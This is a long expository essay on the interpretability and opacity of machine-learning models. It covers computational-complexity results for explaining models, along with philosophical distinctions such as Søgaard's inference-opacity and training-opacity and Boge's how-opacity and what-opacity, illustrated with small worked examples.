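Combining simple models can also make explanation hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. With only two linear models, checking whether a set is sufficient becomes coNP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard as it is for a multilayer network. The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least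 the target, and another whether it is at most the target. Both tests pass only if the sum equals the target, and deciding whether any selection of the numbers passes both is NP-complete.

Ensembles of decision trees are different. They are hard to explain even if every tree is tiny, but most of the queries take polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient set, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally easier to explain than many shallow ones.

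*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to features whose effects depend on one another. The paper starts from neural additive models, which have a separate small network for each feature and add up the results. Finding the smallest sufficient set for such a model takes only about as many verification queries as there are features. In each query, a program tries to prove that the output stays the same for every input in a certain range. These queries are NP-hard in general, but the programs that answer them have improved greatly in recent years.

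Once a model also has parts that depend on several features together, the search becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if the number of features per part is bounded. Refaeli and colleagues avoid this hardness either by requiring the interactions to be sparse or by requiring an explanation to hold even when each part of the model takes its own worst value for any feature outside the set.

A model that adds two parts, both of which use the same free feature, illustrates the stricter demand. If the feature is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3. If it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the set of fixed features is sufficient. Under the stricter demand, each part may take its worst value separately, so the total is −4 and the set fails. A set that meets the stricter demand is always sufficient, though a smaller sufficient set may exist. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the two methods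 produced much smaller explanations than the standard procedure of dropping one feature at a time.

The difficulty of explaining a model also depends on the kind of explanation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares explanations of a single output with explanations that hold for every input. A global sufficient set is a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. For the bank's program this is {job, payments, guarantor}, since the program ignores whether the application was online. A single input can have a huge number of sufficient sets without superfluous features, but a model has only one such global set, so dropping superfluous features in any order leads to the smallest one. Finding the smallest global set is coNP-complete for multilayer networks, instead of Σ₂ᵖ-complete as it is for a single input, and takes polynomial time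 for decision trees. For linear models the search becomes harder, because the features can no longer be ranked by their contribution to one particular decision.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the requirement further by accepting a global set if fixing its features preserves the output with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the inputs. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, a computer can find such a set, with no superfluous features, in polynomial time even for a neural network. The corresponding problem for a single output remains NP-hard. However, the bank can learn from a global set only which features its program uses, not why the program approved Ana's loan. The strict version of a global set often includes nearly all the features, in which case the bank learns very little from it.

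Some of the difficulty comes from outside the model. A sufficient set has to guarantee the output for all values of the other features, including nonsensical ones. If a classifier distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, a set of pixels may fail the test only because the output could change if the rest of the image were filled in with part of a cat. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs. These require a second model to recognise realistic inputs, which may have to be a neural network. In that case, finding a sufficient set without superfluous features is NP-hard even if the classifier is a simple decision tree, because it is hard to describe what images of digits look like.

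### How much the complexity results show

These are all worst-case results. Under standard assumptions, they rule out a method that quickly explains every model of a given type, but most models of that type may still be easy to explain. The proofs use networks built to encode a logical puzzle, and a network trained on photographs may contain nothing like one. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for an analysis of what makes models hard to interpret in practice.

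Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows as models get larger, so no single network belongs to one. The "exclusive or" network has multiple layers but only four possible inputs, and a person can answer every query about it in a minute. Researchers have to study a particular large network to find out whether it is hard to explain.

A more basic objection is that people may not understand an explanation even when it can be computed. The smallest sufficient set for a linear model with 10,000 features takes little time to find, but it may contain 4,000 features, and nobody would learn much from the list. Even when a smallest set of pixels that guarantees the output "cat" is small, it doesn't show what those pixels have to do with cats. Creel makes the related point that the factors behind a machine's classifications often differ in kind from what people regard as reasons.

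Conversely, a model may be easy to understand even though some queries about it are hard or have an unmanageable number of answers. Anyone can follow the path through a small decision tree from the first question to the output. The features on that path are a sufficient set, and a person may find them a good explanation without knowing whether a smaller set exists. Similarly, suppose a bank approves every applicant who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. An applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 smallest sufficient sets, one for each choice of 10 conditions, but a single sentence explains the decision.

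The complexity results are best read as proof that some exact questions about a model can be hard to answer even when nothing about the model is hidden. They do not show that people's difficulties with neural networks generally come from this hardness, and researchers in this field do not claim that they do. Barceló and colleagues say that theirs is not the definitive notion of interpretability, and Bassan and colleagues, in their work on ensembles, distinguish "computational interpretability" from human understanding.

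Essential epistemic opacity depends on the limits of a certain kind of knower, whereas the hardness results hold for any ordinary computer. Even an AI assistant that works through a network's parameters a million times faster than a person has no fast general method for finding smallest sufficient sets, unless P = NP.

### The cause and the ignorance

Epistemic opacity is a person's ignorance about a process, and computational opacity is one possible cause of it. Doboszewski and Elder refer to both when they write that simulations are opaque because the computation is complex, and that an algorithm may be opaque only to some of its users. The computation is equally complex for everyone, but some users may know things about it that others don't.

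Secrecy can keep people ignorant of a computation that is easy to understand. If the bank withholds its formula, Ana does not know why it approved her loan, but she could work out every answer given above within minutes of seeing the four weights. Scientists whose telescope has had a bit flip may also not know something important, even though their program is simple and they know every line of it.

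A question about a network can be computationally hard to answer even when a particular person already knows the answer. Suppose an engineer chooses a password of 200 binary digits and scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Websites use such functions to store passwords. The engineer then builds a network that scrambles its input in the same way and outputs 1 only if the result matches the scrambled password. This is possible because multilayer networks can imitate any logical circuit. The engineer already knows an input that produces a 1, but other people would have to search among about 10⁶⁰ candidates to find one, even if they had every parameter and understood the design.

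A system can also avoid being epistemically opaque to a person because the part that resists understanding is irrelevant to what they want to know. Duede describes how mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots, the signature, from geometric ones. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The mathematicians measured which inputs affected the predictions most, found that three stood out, and used these to formulate a conjecture. They then proved a theorem about the connection by ordinary mathematical means, so nobody had to understand the network's rule to check the proof. The network's opacity therefore doesn't matter to someone who wants to know why the theorem is true, though it still matters to someone who wants to know why the network predicted a certain signature.

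Whether a system is computationally opaque also depends on what people are trying to find out about it, so calling a network computationally opaque is incomplete without specifying the question. In a decision tree, for example, it is easy to count the inputs that get a certain output but hard to find the smallest set of input features sufficient for an output. With a neural network, researchers may be able to compute which features it relies on across a whole dataset but not which ones it relies on for a single output.

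## Opacity of a network's outputs and opacity of its training

Anders Søgaard's *On the opacity of deep neural networks* defines two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives an output y for an input x. It is training-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters resulted from its training data.

The definitions refer to experts who can inspect the network, so they exclude opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. The words "in general" mean that a network can be opaque even if experts can explain some of its outputs. For example, an engineer may discover that snow in the background led a network to label one photograph "wolf", but the network is still inference-opaque if nobody can explain its other labels.

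The definitions do not specify what the experts may inspect. Søgaard writes that how a network arrived at its function is inaccessible unless one has the training history, a full record of the training run. Stein and Raidl are less hopeful, even for designers with full access.

Søgaard compares two ways of explaining a network's output to two ways a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis. Explaining an output by features of the input is like pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output, is like saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

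The comparison is loose, because both of the doctor's answers justify a diagnosis, whereas training-opacity is about parameters. A doctor who names the earlier patients has not explained how seeing them changed what they look for. Even naming the influential examples is difficult for networks. If engineers start two networks from different random values and train them on the same data in the same order, different examples will influence each one, because how much a network changes in response to an example depends on its state at that moment.

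Both kinds of opacity are epistemic because they are gaps in what experts know. Each may also have a source in the computation, and Søgaard proposes a different one for each.

| Kind of opacity | What experts do not know | What in the computation may cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-opacity | Why the trained network gives output y for input x | The large number of parameters |
| Training-opacity | How the training data led to the parameters | Incremental training, in which the order of the batches can affect the result |

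Someone who rejects both of Søgaard's proposed causes can still accept that the two gaps in knowledge are different.

### Three cases that separate the two kinds

Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque, if engineers trained it on shuffled data and did not keep the order. A small film recommender illustrates this. Each film has a score for action and a score for romance, with 0 as the average. The program recommends a film if

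w₁ · action + w₂ · romance > 0

Both weights start at 0. When the program fails to recommend a film that the viewer liked, it adds the film's two scores to the two weights. When it recommends a film that the viewer disliked, it subtracts the scores from the weights. This is the perceptron, a very early learning method for a network with a single neuron.

Suppose the viewer liked film A, with scores (2, 1), and film B, with scores (1, 2). If A comes first, the weights become (2, 1). The sum for B is then 4, so the program correctly recommends B and the weights don't change. If B comes first, the weights become (1, 2), and the program correctly recommends A. Further passes through the data change neither set of weights. But for a new film with scores (1, −1), the weights (2, 1) give a sum of 1 and a recommendation, while the weights (1, 2) give −1 and no recommendation.

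Anyone can explain the recommendations of the version with weights (2, 1), which counts action twice as heavily as romance. Explaining why it has those weights requires knowing that film A came first. With only two films, a person can work out the order from the weights. This soon becomes hopeless as films are added, since even 20 films can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and real training data contain far more examples.

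The example shows that experts can have one kind of knowledge without the other. It does not show that training would be hard to understand even with full access, because anyone with a saved list of the films in order could replay the updates and give the reason for each. If training-opacity were only a matter of lost records, engineers could end it by saving the records.

A vast decision tree is the reverse case. The program that builds the tree chooses each question by counting. Suppose 100 patients in the data reach one point in the tree, and 50 of them are ill. Of the 50 patients with a fever, 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the 50 without one. Of the 50 patients with a cough, 26 are ill, compared with 24 of the 50 without one. The program chooses the fever question because it separates the ill from the healthy much better. It then repeats this for each group. The order of the patients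 in the data doesn't affect the counts.

An expert can therefore explain why any given question is in the tree. But Søgaard asks the reader to imagine thousands or millions of nested if-then statements, too many for anyone to keep in mind well enough to explain the tree's outputs. The example works best when a single output depends on thousands of answers. A balanced tree with about a million yes-or-no questions asks only 20 of them for any one input, and a person can read through 20 answers.

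Søgaard also applies a looser standard to training than to outputs. He grants that a very large model may be hard to predict as a whole, but still calls its training transparent because each parameter is easy to explain by itself. Each question in the tree is also easy to explain by itself, yet he calls the tree inference-opaque because nobody can take in all the questions together. The tree still differs from a neural network, whose individual weights usually have no such simple explanation.

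The third case is a hypothetical network with no training history, whose random starting values happen to be exactly the parameters that another network reached through training. Both networks would compute the same function in the same way, so experts would find their outputs equally hard to explain. But the untrained network has never processed any data, so there is no question of how data led to its parameters. Søgaard concludes that inference-opacity does not depend on training history.

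Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give an idea of how much luck this would take. They started from the trained parameters of Pythia 31M, a small language model, and measured how far the parameters could move in various directions before the model's predictions changed by more than a small amount. From these distances they estimated the chance that randomly drawn parameters would land in the surrounding region of nearly identical behaviour. The chance is about 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, roughly that of guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Drawing exactly the same parameters, as in Søgaard's case, would be even less likely.

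Søgaard's argument requires only that the draw is possible, so the tiny probability does not refute it. A less fanciful version is "Guess & Check", a method described by Scherlis and Belrose that draws parameters at random until a network fits the training data well enough. Researchers have used it on very simple tasks, but it is unsettled how well the resulting networks handle new data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that they generally do worse than networks trained with gradients, but that the difference tends to shrink as the training set grows. They studied binary networks, which are much simpler than those in practical use. The history of a guessed network is simple, since the computer just kept drawing parameters until a network fit the data, but knowing this history does nothing to explain the network's outputs.

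Knowing how a network was trained can still provide clues about its outputs. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. A new patient with bushy eyebrows suspects that they influenced her diagnosis. Someone who knew about Mary's earlier patients would have good reason to investigate this, but would not yet know whether the eyebrows affected the diagnosis.

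### How a network learns and what it learns

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge drew a similar distinction between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how a deep neural network changes its function in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned, meaning the features of the data that make its predictions successful.

One of Boge's examples comes from particle physics. Detectors record basic quantities, such as the momentum of each particle. Physicists use these to calculate more informative ones, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it could reach the detector. In 2014, Pierre Baldi and colleagues compared several learning methods on simulated collisions. Shallow networks and decision trees did much worse when given only the basic quantities. Deep networks did nearly as well without the calculated quantities as with them, and Baldi and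 colleagues concluded that the deep networks had learned the same information from the basic quantities. The physicists knew which quantities to look for because they had chosen a familiar problem. In a search for unknown particles, a network might rely on a pattern that nobody has a concept for.

Boge argues that what-opacity is not merely a consequence of how-opacity. He counts two aspects of a process's opacity as independent if researchers can address them with separate sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. For neural networks, one set describes the method and includes the weights and activation functions. The other describes the task and includes physical quantities or parts of proteins. He supports his claim with one study of each kind of opacity.

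The study of the method is by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They measured how much information each layer of a network carries about the input and about the desired output. For an input X and a layer T, the mutual information is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and p stands for probability. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

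The nine-parameter network for "exclusive or" shows what this measures. If its four possible inputs are equally likely, the input contains 2 bits. The hidden layer has the values (1, 0) for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it carries only 1.5 bits about the input. It still carries the full 1 bit about the desired output, since each pair of hidden values goes with only one correct answer. The lost half bit would distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), which is unnecessary because both inputs have the same correct answer.

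Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks of up to seven layers to sort inputs into two classes by a fixed rule. Each input consisted of 12 binary values, so there were only 4,096 possible inputs, few enough to go through them all. Across 50 training runs from different random starting values, they observed that the layers gained information about the desired output in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase, which they called compression.

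Later research has cast doubt on the compression phase. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes the evidence for it as inconclusive and many of the earlier analyses as unreliable, because the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate mutual information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for example, sorted each neuron's values into 30 intervals and treated all values in an interval as equal. Boge knew of earlier criticism and thought his argument did not depend on the details. This is true if "addressing" how-opacity means investigating it, but an unreliable result is weak support if it means reducing how-opacity.

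It is also doubtful whether the study keeps the variables separate. Mutual information describes a layer's relation to the input or desired output, not the layer alone. Boge answers that the task stayed fixed and that the meaning of the inputs did not affect the result. He is right about the meaning, since relabelling the inputs leaves mutual information unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also report the same results with other kinds of rule. But the measurements still depend on how the inputs relate to the desired outputs, which is a feature of the task.

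For the study of the task, Boge turns to *What is the Machine Learning?* by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017). They simulated collisions that produce an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. The pair could come from a hypothetical new particle or from an ordinary process involving a photon, and a network had to tell which source it came from. They then removed one physical quantity at a time from the data using a method they call planing, after the woodworking technique.

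To plane a variable such as mass, researchers give each collision a weight that compensates for how common its value is. If 200 collisions fall into one range of masses and 50 into another, each of the 200 gets a weight of 1/200 and each of the 50 gets 1/50, so both ranges count equally. Once they have done this for both kinds of collision, mass no longer helps to tell the two kinds apart. They then train a new network on the weighted data and measure how much worse it does.

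The researchers measured success by the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen collision with the new particle than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In one version of the simulation, a deep network reached 0.989 on the original data and 0.494 after they removed the mass, so nothing else in the data had helped. In a second version, the new particle interacted differently with other matter. A simple network without hidden layers fell from 0.763 to 0.627 when they removed the mass. It fell to 0.524 when they also removed a quantity that compares the motion of the electron and positron along the beam, and a deep network reached only 0.532 on the same data.

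As Boge's criterion requires, Chang and colleagues did not need to know how any network's weights had changed during training. But they trained new networks instead of examining the original one's internal workings, and they say that they are not recovering its formula. Their method reveals which information in the data is useful for the task. To conclude that the original network used this information, one has to assume that it used nearly everything available. Suppose that all scans of sick patients come from one hospital, which also prints a stamp on its scans. Planing away the information about the hospital would also remove the information in the stamp, so the method would not show which of the two the network had relied on.

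Boge's criterion also concerns the tools of an investigation, and people can use different tools to answer the same question. A mechanic may find out why a car stalls by listening to the engine or by testing the fuel. Separate variables therefore don't prove that there are two gaps in knowledge. Søgaard's cases are more direct evidence, because each has one gap without the other.

How-opacity is close to training-opacity, but what-opacity differs from inference-opacity. Someone may know that a network has learned to use the mass of a particle and still not know why it gave one collision a score of 0.7 and another 0.9. Conversely, someone can explain every output of the "exclusive or" network in terms of its inputs without knowing whether the inputs represent switches in a circuit or the truth of two statements. Søgaard calls the two distinctions only loosely related.

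### Other ways to divide the subject

Stein and Raidl separate prediction opacity from learning opacity. Humphreys used the single term "representational opacity" for neural networks. Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adopts Søgaard's two definitions and adds a third notion, update opacity.

| Author | What people do not know about the trained network | What people do not know about its training |
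|---|---|---|
| Søgaard | Why it gives output y for input x | How the data led to the parameters |
| Boge | What it has learned from the data | How it changes in response to data |
| Stein and Raidl | Which real-world patterns its function encodes | How and why the weights develop as they do |
| Humphreys | What its internal representations refer to | How it constructs these representations |
| Hatherley | As Søgaard, and also why a new version gives a different output from an old one | As Søgaard |

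Prediction opacity is closer to Boge's what-opacity than to inference-opacity, because it concerns patterns in the world. Learning opacity is broader than training-opacity, because it covers any puzzling feature of how the weights develop. Examples include how quickly training converges and "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. Engineers could know exactly how each batch changed the parameters and still not understand why the improvement came so late.

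Humphreys' term covers both sides of Søgaard's distinction. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* explains that Humphreys considered a network's representations implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people must transform or interpret the numbers to find out what they refer to, and often do not know how. They are distributed because many neurons together represent one feature, and each neuron helps to represent many features. In an ordinary scientific model, by contrast, one variable usually stands for one thing, such as temperature.

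The chapter illustrates the change with an example from psychiatry. Psychiatrists can help choose the features that a program takes from brain images, such as cortical thickness, and can explain their choices. When a network constructs its own features, researchers may know neither how it arrived at them nor what they mean. Representational opacity is a good name for this combined problem, but anyone who uses it still has to say which part is at issue, because researchers who can explain how training produced a feature may still not know what it refers to.

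Hatherley's update opacity arises when engineers retrain a system that is already in use. For example, a doctor might enter the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and receive different diagnoses. Hatherley classifies the inability to explain this difference as a subtype of inference-opacity, because it concerns outputs. The classification fits if the doctor wants to know how the two versions arrive at their diagnoses, but the question of why the new data changed the system in this way is about training.

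Doboszewski and Elder mention a different distinction, which the philosopher Emily Sullivan draws between internal opacity, which concerns how a model works, and external opacity, which concerns its relation to the world. A radiologist could understand exactly how a network gets from an X-ray to the output "pneumonia" and still not know whether the features it uses are signs of the disease. Søgaard discusses only internal opacity. What-opacity and prediction opacity partly concern external opacity, which is one reason they do not match inference-opacity.

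### Whether deep networks are opaque in a unique way

Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep learning, with nothing comparable in simulations or other scientific models. A simulation's results depend only on its starting conditions and on equations and code that people wrote, but a deep network can find a useful pattern that nobody has described.

Søgaard denies that neural networks are uniquely opaque. He lists five other learning algorithms that are large, train incrementally, and rely on internal variables that nobody has assigned a meaning to. One is the online random forest, an ensemble of decision trees updated as new data arrive. The other four are kernel methods, which make predictions based on the similarity between data points. He also notes that people commonly attribute inference-opacity to some kernel methods and to "stacked" combinations of models.

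Boge and Søgaard are partly addressing different questions. Boge mainly compares deep learning with simulations, while Søgaard compares it with other kinds of machine learning. They also mean different things by opacity. Søgaard recognises this, and says that if what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ from inference-opacity, which is not unique to them.

But what-opacity does not seem to be unique to deep networks either. A kernel method that sorts X-rays could rely on a pattern that no radiologist has noticed, in which case people would not know what it had learned. Boge could reply that in the benchmark by Baldi and colleagues, only the deep networks did well without the quantities that physicists had calculated. This is evidence that deep networks find patterns that other methods miss, but it does not show that people always know which patterns the other methods have found.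 Boge's claim is therefore more convincing as a contrast between machine learning and simulation than between deep networks and all other learning methods.

### A known procedure with an unexplained result

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey appear to contradict Søgaard more directly. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, they treat only the trained network as opaque and see "nothing mysterious or opaque" about how people train such models.

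Both claims can be true because "how" means something different in each. Duede and Davey mean how to carry out the training, while Søgaard asks how particular parameters resulted from particular data. The film recommender's training procedure takes a few sentences to describe, but someone who knows it perfectly still cannot explain the weights (2, 1) without knowing which film came first.

Duede and Davey ask when a computer's output can give mathematicians knowledge that rests on reasoning alone. They think the output of the program used to prove the four-colour theorem can do this, because the program checked each case as a mathematician would. They contrast it with an imaginary network that has learned to recognise maps for which four colours are enough and has never made a mistake. The network's answers would be strong evidence, but nobody could say what method it was using. A record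 of its training would not solve this problem, because mathematicians would still need to know whether the method is valid. Duede and Davey therefore had little reason to ask Søgaard's question.

Duede and Davey attribute the opacity of trained networks partly to the "semi-stochastic" process that sets the weights. But a network that had the same parameters by luck would be just as hard to explain, so the process cannot be what makes the outputs hard to explain. Duede and Davey could reply that training is still why such networks exist, just as firing in a kiln is why a clay pot is brittle. A pot with the same structure would be equally brittle however it was made. Similarly, training may produce an inference-opaque network, but something about the network itself must make its outputs hard to explain.

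## The argument that size causes one kind and incremental training the other

Søgaard thinks that a network's outputs are hard to explain because it has so many parameters, and that its training is hard to explain because it is incremental. Other authors have blamed opacity on one or another of five properties that nearly all deep neural networks share. He checks each property against both kinds of opacity:

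- Size: the network has an overwhelming number of parameters.
- Continuity: it computes with numbers on a continuous scale instead of symbols or yes-or-no values.
- Nonlinearity: the boundary between its possible answers does not follow from a single weighted sum of the inputs.
- Instrumentality: it relies on internal variables that nobody has given a meaning.
- Incrementality: training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of data, in a particular order.

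The source of a network's opacity affects what engineers should try in order to reduce it. For example, if continuity is not a source of opacity, restricting every parameter to two values will not make a network transparent.

### Adding one property at a time

Because a network may have several sources of opacity, Søgaard rejects the test of removing one property from an opaque network and seeing whether it becomes transparent. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

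*On the opacity of deep neural networks* therefore starts with a transparent model, adds one property in the most natural way, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that this is John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Mill compared two cases that differ in only one respect and attributed any difference in the outcome to it.

Søgaard's transparent models are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. His example tree outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is a form of the "exclusive or" rule.

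Søgaard's Naive Bayes example uses only shape and starts from even odds between classes 1 and 0. The published probabilities for class 0, 0.5 for boxes and 0.1 for cylinders, are wrong because they don't add up to 1, and they lead to a tie for cylinders. The corrected figures below use 0.5 for both and produce the classifications Søgaard intended.

| Shape | Probability in class 1 | Probability in class 0 | After multiplying by the even odds | Output |
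|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 against 0.25 | 1 (probability 0.64) |
| Cylinder | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 against 0.25 | 0 (probability 0.83) |

The outputs are easy to explain, since boxes are more common in class 1 and cylinders are more common in class 0. The parameters are also easy to explain. If 9 of the 10 training examples in class 1 were boxes, the model's parameter for boxes in that class is 0.9, whatever order the examples came in.

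With these models as a starting point, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Small decision trees and small Naive Bayes models are neither inference-opaque nor training-opaque.
2. A property is sufficient for a kind of opacity if adding it to such a model produces that opacity. It is not sufficient if a model can have the property and stay transparent.
3. Adding size produces inference-opacity but not training-opacity.
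4. A model can be continuous, nonlinear or instrumental and stay transparent in both ways.
5. Adding incremental training produces training-opacity but not inference-opacity.
6. Therefore, of the five properties, only size is sufficient for inference-opacity and only incrementality is sufficient for training-opacity.

### Size

The argument that size causes one kind of opacity rests on the limits of short-term memory. Nobody can keep a billion parameters in mind while working out how they lead to an output. It can even be hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function, because the neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the output, and just ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders.

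Søgaard argues that a Naive Bayes model can become opaque just by growing. Many machine learning researchers would deny this, because each feature contributes independently and a person could go through the parameters one by one to pick out the important ones. Søgaard answers that often no small set of features determines the output. Suppose a model classifies film reviews by their words. A 50-word review may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review may contain eight and four. One can still say, crudely, that these eight words outweigh those four. At the same rate, a 10,000-word review would contain 800 positive words and 400 negative ones, too many to keep in mind.

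But this example varies the length of the review, not the size of the model. A Naive Bayes model with a vocabulary of a million words has at least a million parameters. If it uses only the words that appear in a review, though, a 50-word review involves at most 50 of those words, and the output is as easy to explain as a small model's. Søgaard's argument works better for models that use most of their parameters for every output, as many neural networks do.

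Size does not make the training of these models opaque, in his view, because each parameter still reflects a simple count.

### Continuity and nonlinearity

Small naive Bayes models are transparent even though they calculate with probabilities. They are a counterexample to the argument, made by some authors, that people reason more easily with discrete categories than with continuous quantities.

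Søgaard argues that other linear models are also easy to interpret, in reply to the possible objection that probabilities are an exception because people are used to them. The film recommender with weights of 2 for action and 1 for romance is one example. He also describes a decision tree that checks whether a person is above a certain height and older than 15. The rule is easy to follow even though height and age are continuous. Training such a tree can be just as transparent, since continuous inputs do not make the result depend on the order of the data.

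The tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear and easy to follow, although nonlinear functions are generally harder to understand than linear ones. The ReLU function also resembles familiar rules, such as a tax that applies only to income above a threshold. Søgaard gives another example, in which a Naive Bayes model trained to recognise positive product reviews can also detect opinionated ones. This takes only one more step, a simple nonlinear rule that selects every review whose probability of being positive is either very high or very low.

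A person who understands one nonlinear function might still get lost in a sequence of them. Søgaard considers two threshold functions, with the output of the first as the input of the second:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, and x otherwise

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, and f(x) otherwise

Working through the possible cases gives three simple formulas.

| Input x | f(x) | g(x) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
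| Up to 15 | x | x | 10 gives 10 |
| Above 15, up to 30 | x | 4x + 3 | 20 gives 83 |
| Above 30 | 3x + 4 | 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19 | 40 gives 499 |

Søgaard calls these functions ReLUs, though unlike ReLUs they jump at their thresholds. This doesn't affect his point that a short sequence of them is about as easy to follow as a small decision tree. He accepts that a long sequence would be opaque, but attributes the opacity to its size.

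### Zerilli's fathomable and intelligible models

The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, gives nonlinearity a larger role. He calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, though perhaps not all at once. Every model is at least tractable, because each step is a definite calculation. Simple linear regression has all three qualities. Long lists of rules and random forests, which combine many decision trees, are intelligible but not fathomable. Deep networks and human beings are only tractable.

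Zerilli argues that a large linear model is hard to understand only because of practical limits such as working memory. He considers the opacity of neural networks different in kind, because the effects of many interacting inputs are practically impossible to disentangle.

Søgaard takes him to mean that a nonlinear model cannot be intelligible, and offers as a counterexample a rule that anyone can understand. The rule returns "confident" if the Naive Bayes model for shapes gives class 1 a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. With the corrected figures, the probability is 0.17 for a cylinder and 0.64 for a box, so the model is confident only about cylinders. A single cut-off would give the same results for these two shapes, so the rule is properly nonlinear only for a model with more features, whose probabilities can be low, middling or high.

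The counterexample weakens Zerilli's position less than Søgaard suggests. Zerilli writes that a model is intelligible "so long as linearity is a feature", which makes linearity sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. He also counts random forests as intelligible, although they are not linear. But if linearity does not separate random forests from neural networks, his classification leaves it unclear why the forests are intelligible and the networks are not.

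Søgaard also objects that engineers can rewrite neural networks as decision trees. He argues that if networks are always unintelligible, decision trees should be too, and that only size can resolve this paradox.

For a ReLU network, such a tree can check each neuron in turn to see whether its total is above zero. Once all the answers are known, the network reduces to a weighted sum. Two neurons give at most 4 combinations of answers, 20 give up to about a million, and 100 give up to about 10³⁰. A small network therefore becomes a small tree and a large network may become an impossibly large one, which fits Søgaard's view. But the branches exist only because of the ReLUs, and without them the whole tree would be a single formula. Each check may also involve a weighted sum of all the inputs, whereas an ordinary tree checks one feature at a time, such as fever.

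### Variables without a meaning

Søgaard argues against the suspicion that networks are opaque because their hidden neurons have no inherent meaning. He points out that scientists constantly combine several quantities into one. They multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, and mass is itself the product of volume and density. A decision tree that uses mass is no harder to understand than one that uses only quantities people measure directly.

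This is a weak test, because mass is a compound variable with a familiar meaning. To add instrumentality, one needs a variable that nobody can interpret. Søgaard's example of clustering is better, because clustering methods sort data into groups that need not correspond to any known category. For instance, one might divide a shop's customers by what they buy into five groups that nobody has a name for. Researchers traditionally regard these methods as transparent.

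A person can explain why the program put a customer in the third group by pointing out that the customer's purchases are closest to that group's average. This is enough to avoid inference-opacity, but it does not explain what kind of people are in the third group, which is the sort of question that Boge's what-opacity concerns. Søgaard's verdict on instrumentality therefore depends on his definition of opacity, and someone interested in what a model has learned could reasonably disagree.

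Some clustering methods also have transparent training. Agglomerative clustering starts with each item as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. If there are no ties, the result does not depend on the order of the data or on a random starting point, even though the groups have no agreed meaning.

### Incremental training and the order of the data

Incremental training can make a model's parameters hard to explain, even when the model is tiny. The film recommender ended up with different weights depending on which of two films came first in training, whereas Naive Bayes gets the same counts in any order. Incremental training does not make outputs hard to explain, because a network that had the same parameters by luck would be just as inference-opaque.

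Some incremental methods also give the same result whatever order the training examples arrive in. Paul Utgoff's *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* introduced one called ID5R in 1989. It builds the same tree as ID3, an older method that needs all the examples at once. Both methods choose the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits.

Utgoff illustrates ID5R with eight people, described by height, hair colour and eye colour, three of whom belong to the class the tree should recognise. After three examples, eye colour replaces height as the first question. After all eight, the best first question is hair colour, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.50 bits, compared with 0.61 for eye colour and 0.95 for height. These figures depend only on how many people with each feature belong to the class, so the order of the examples cannot change the final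 choice, provided the method always breaks ties the same way.

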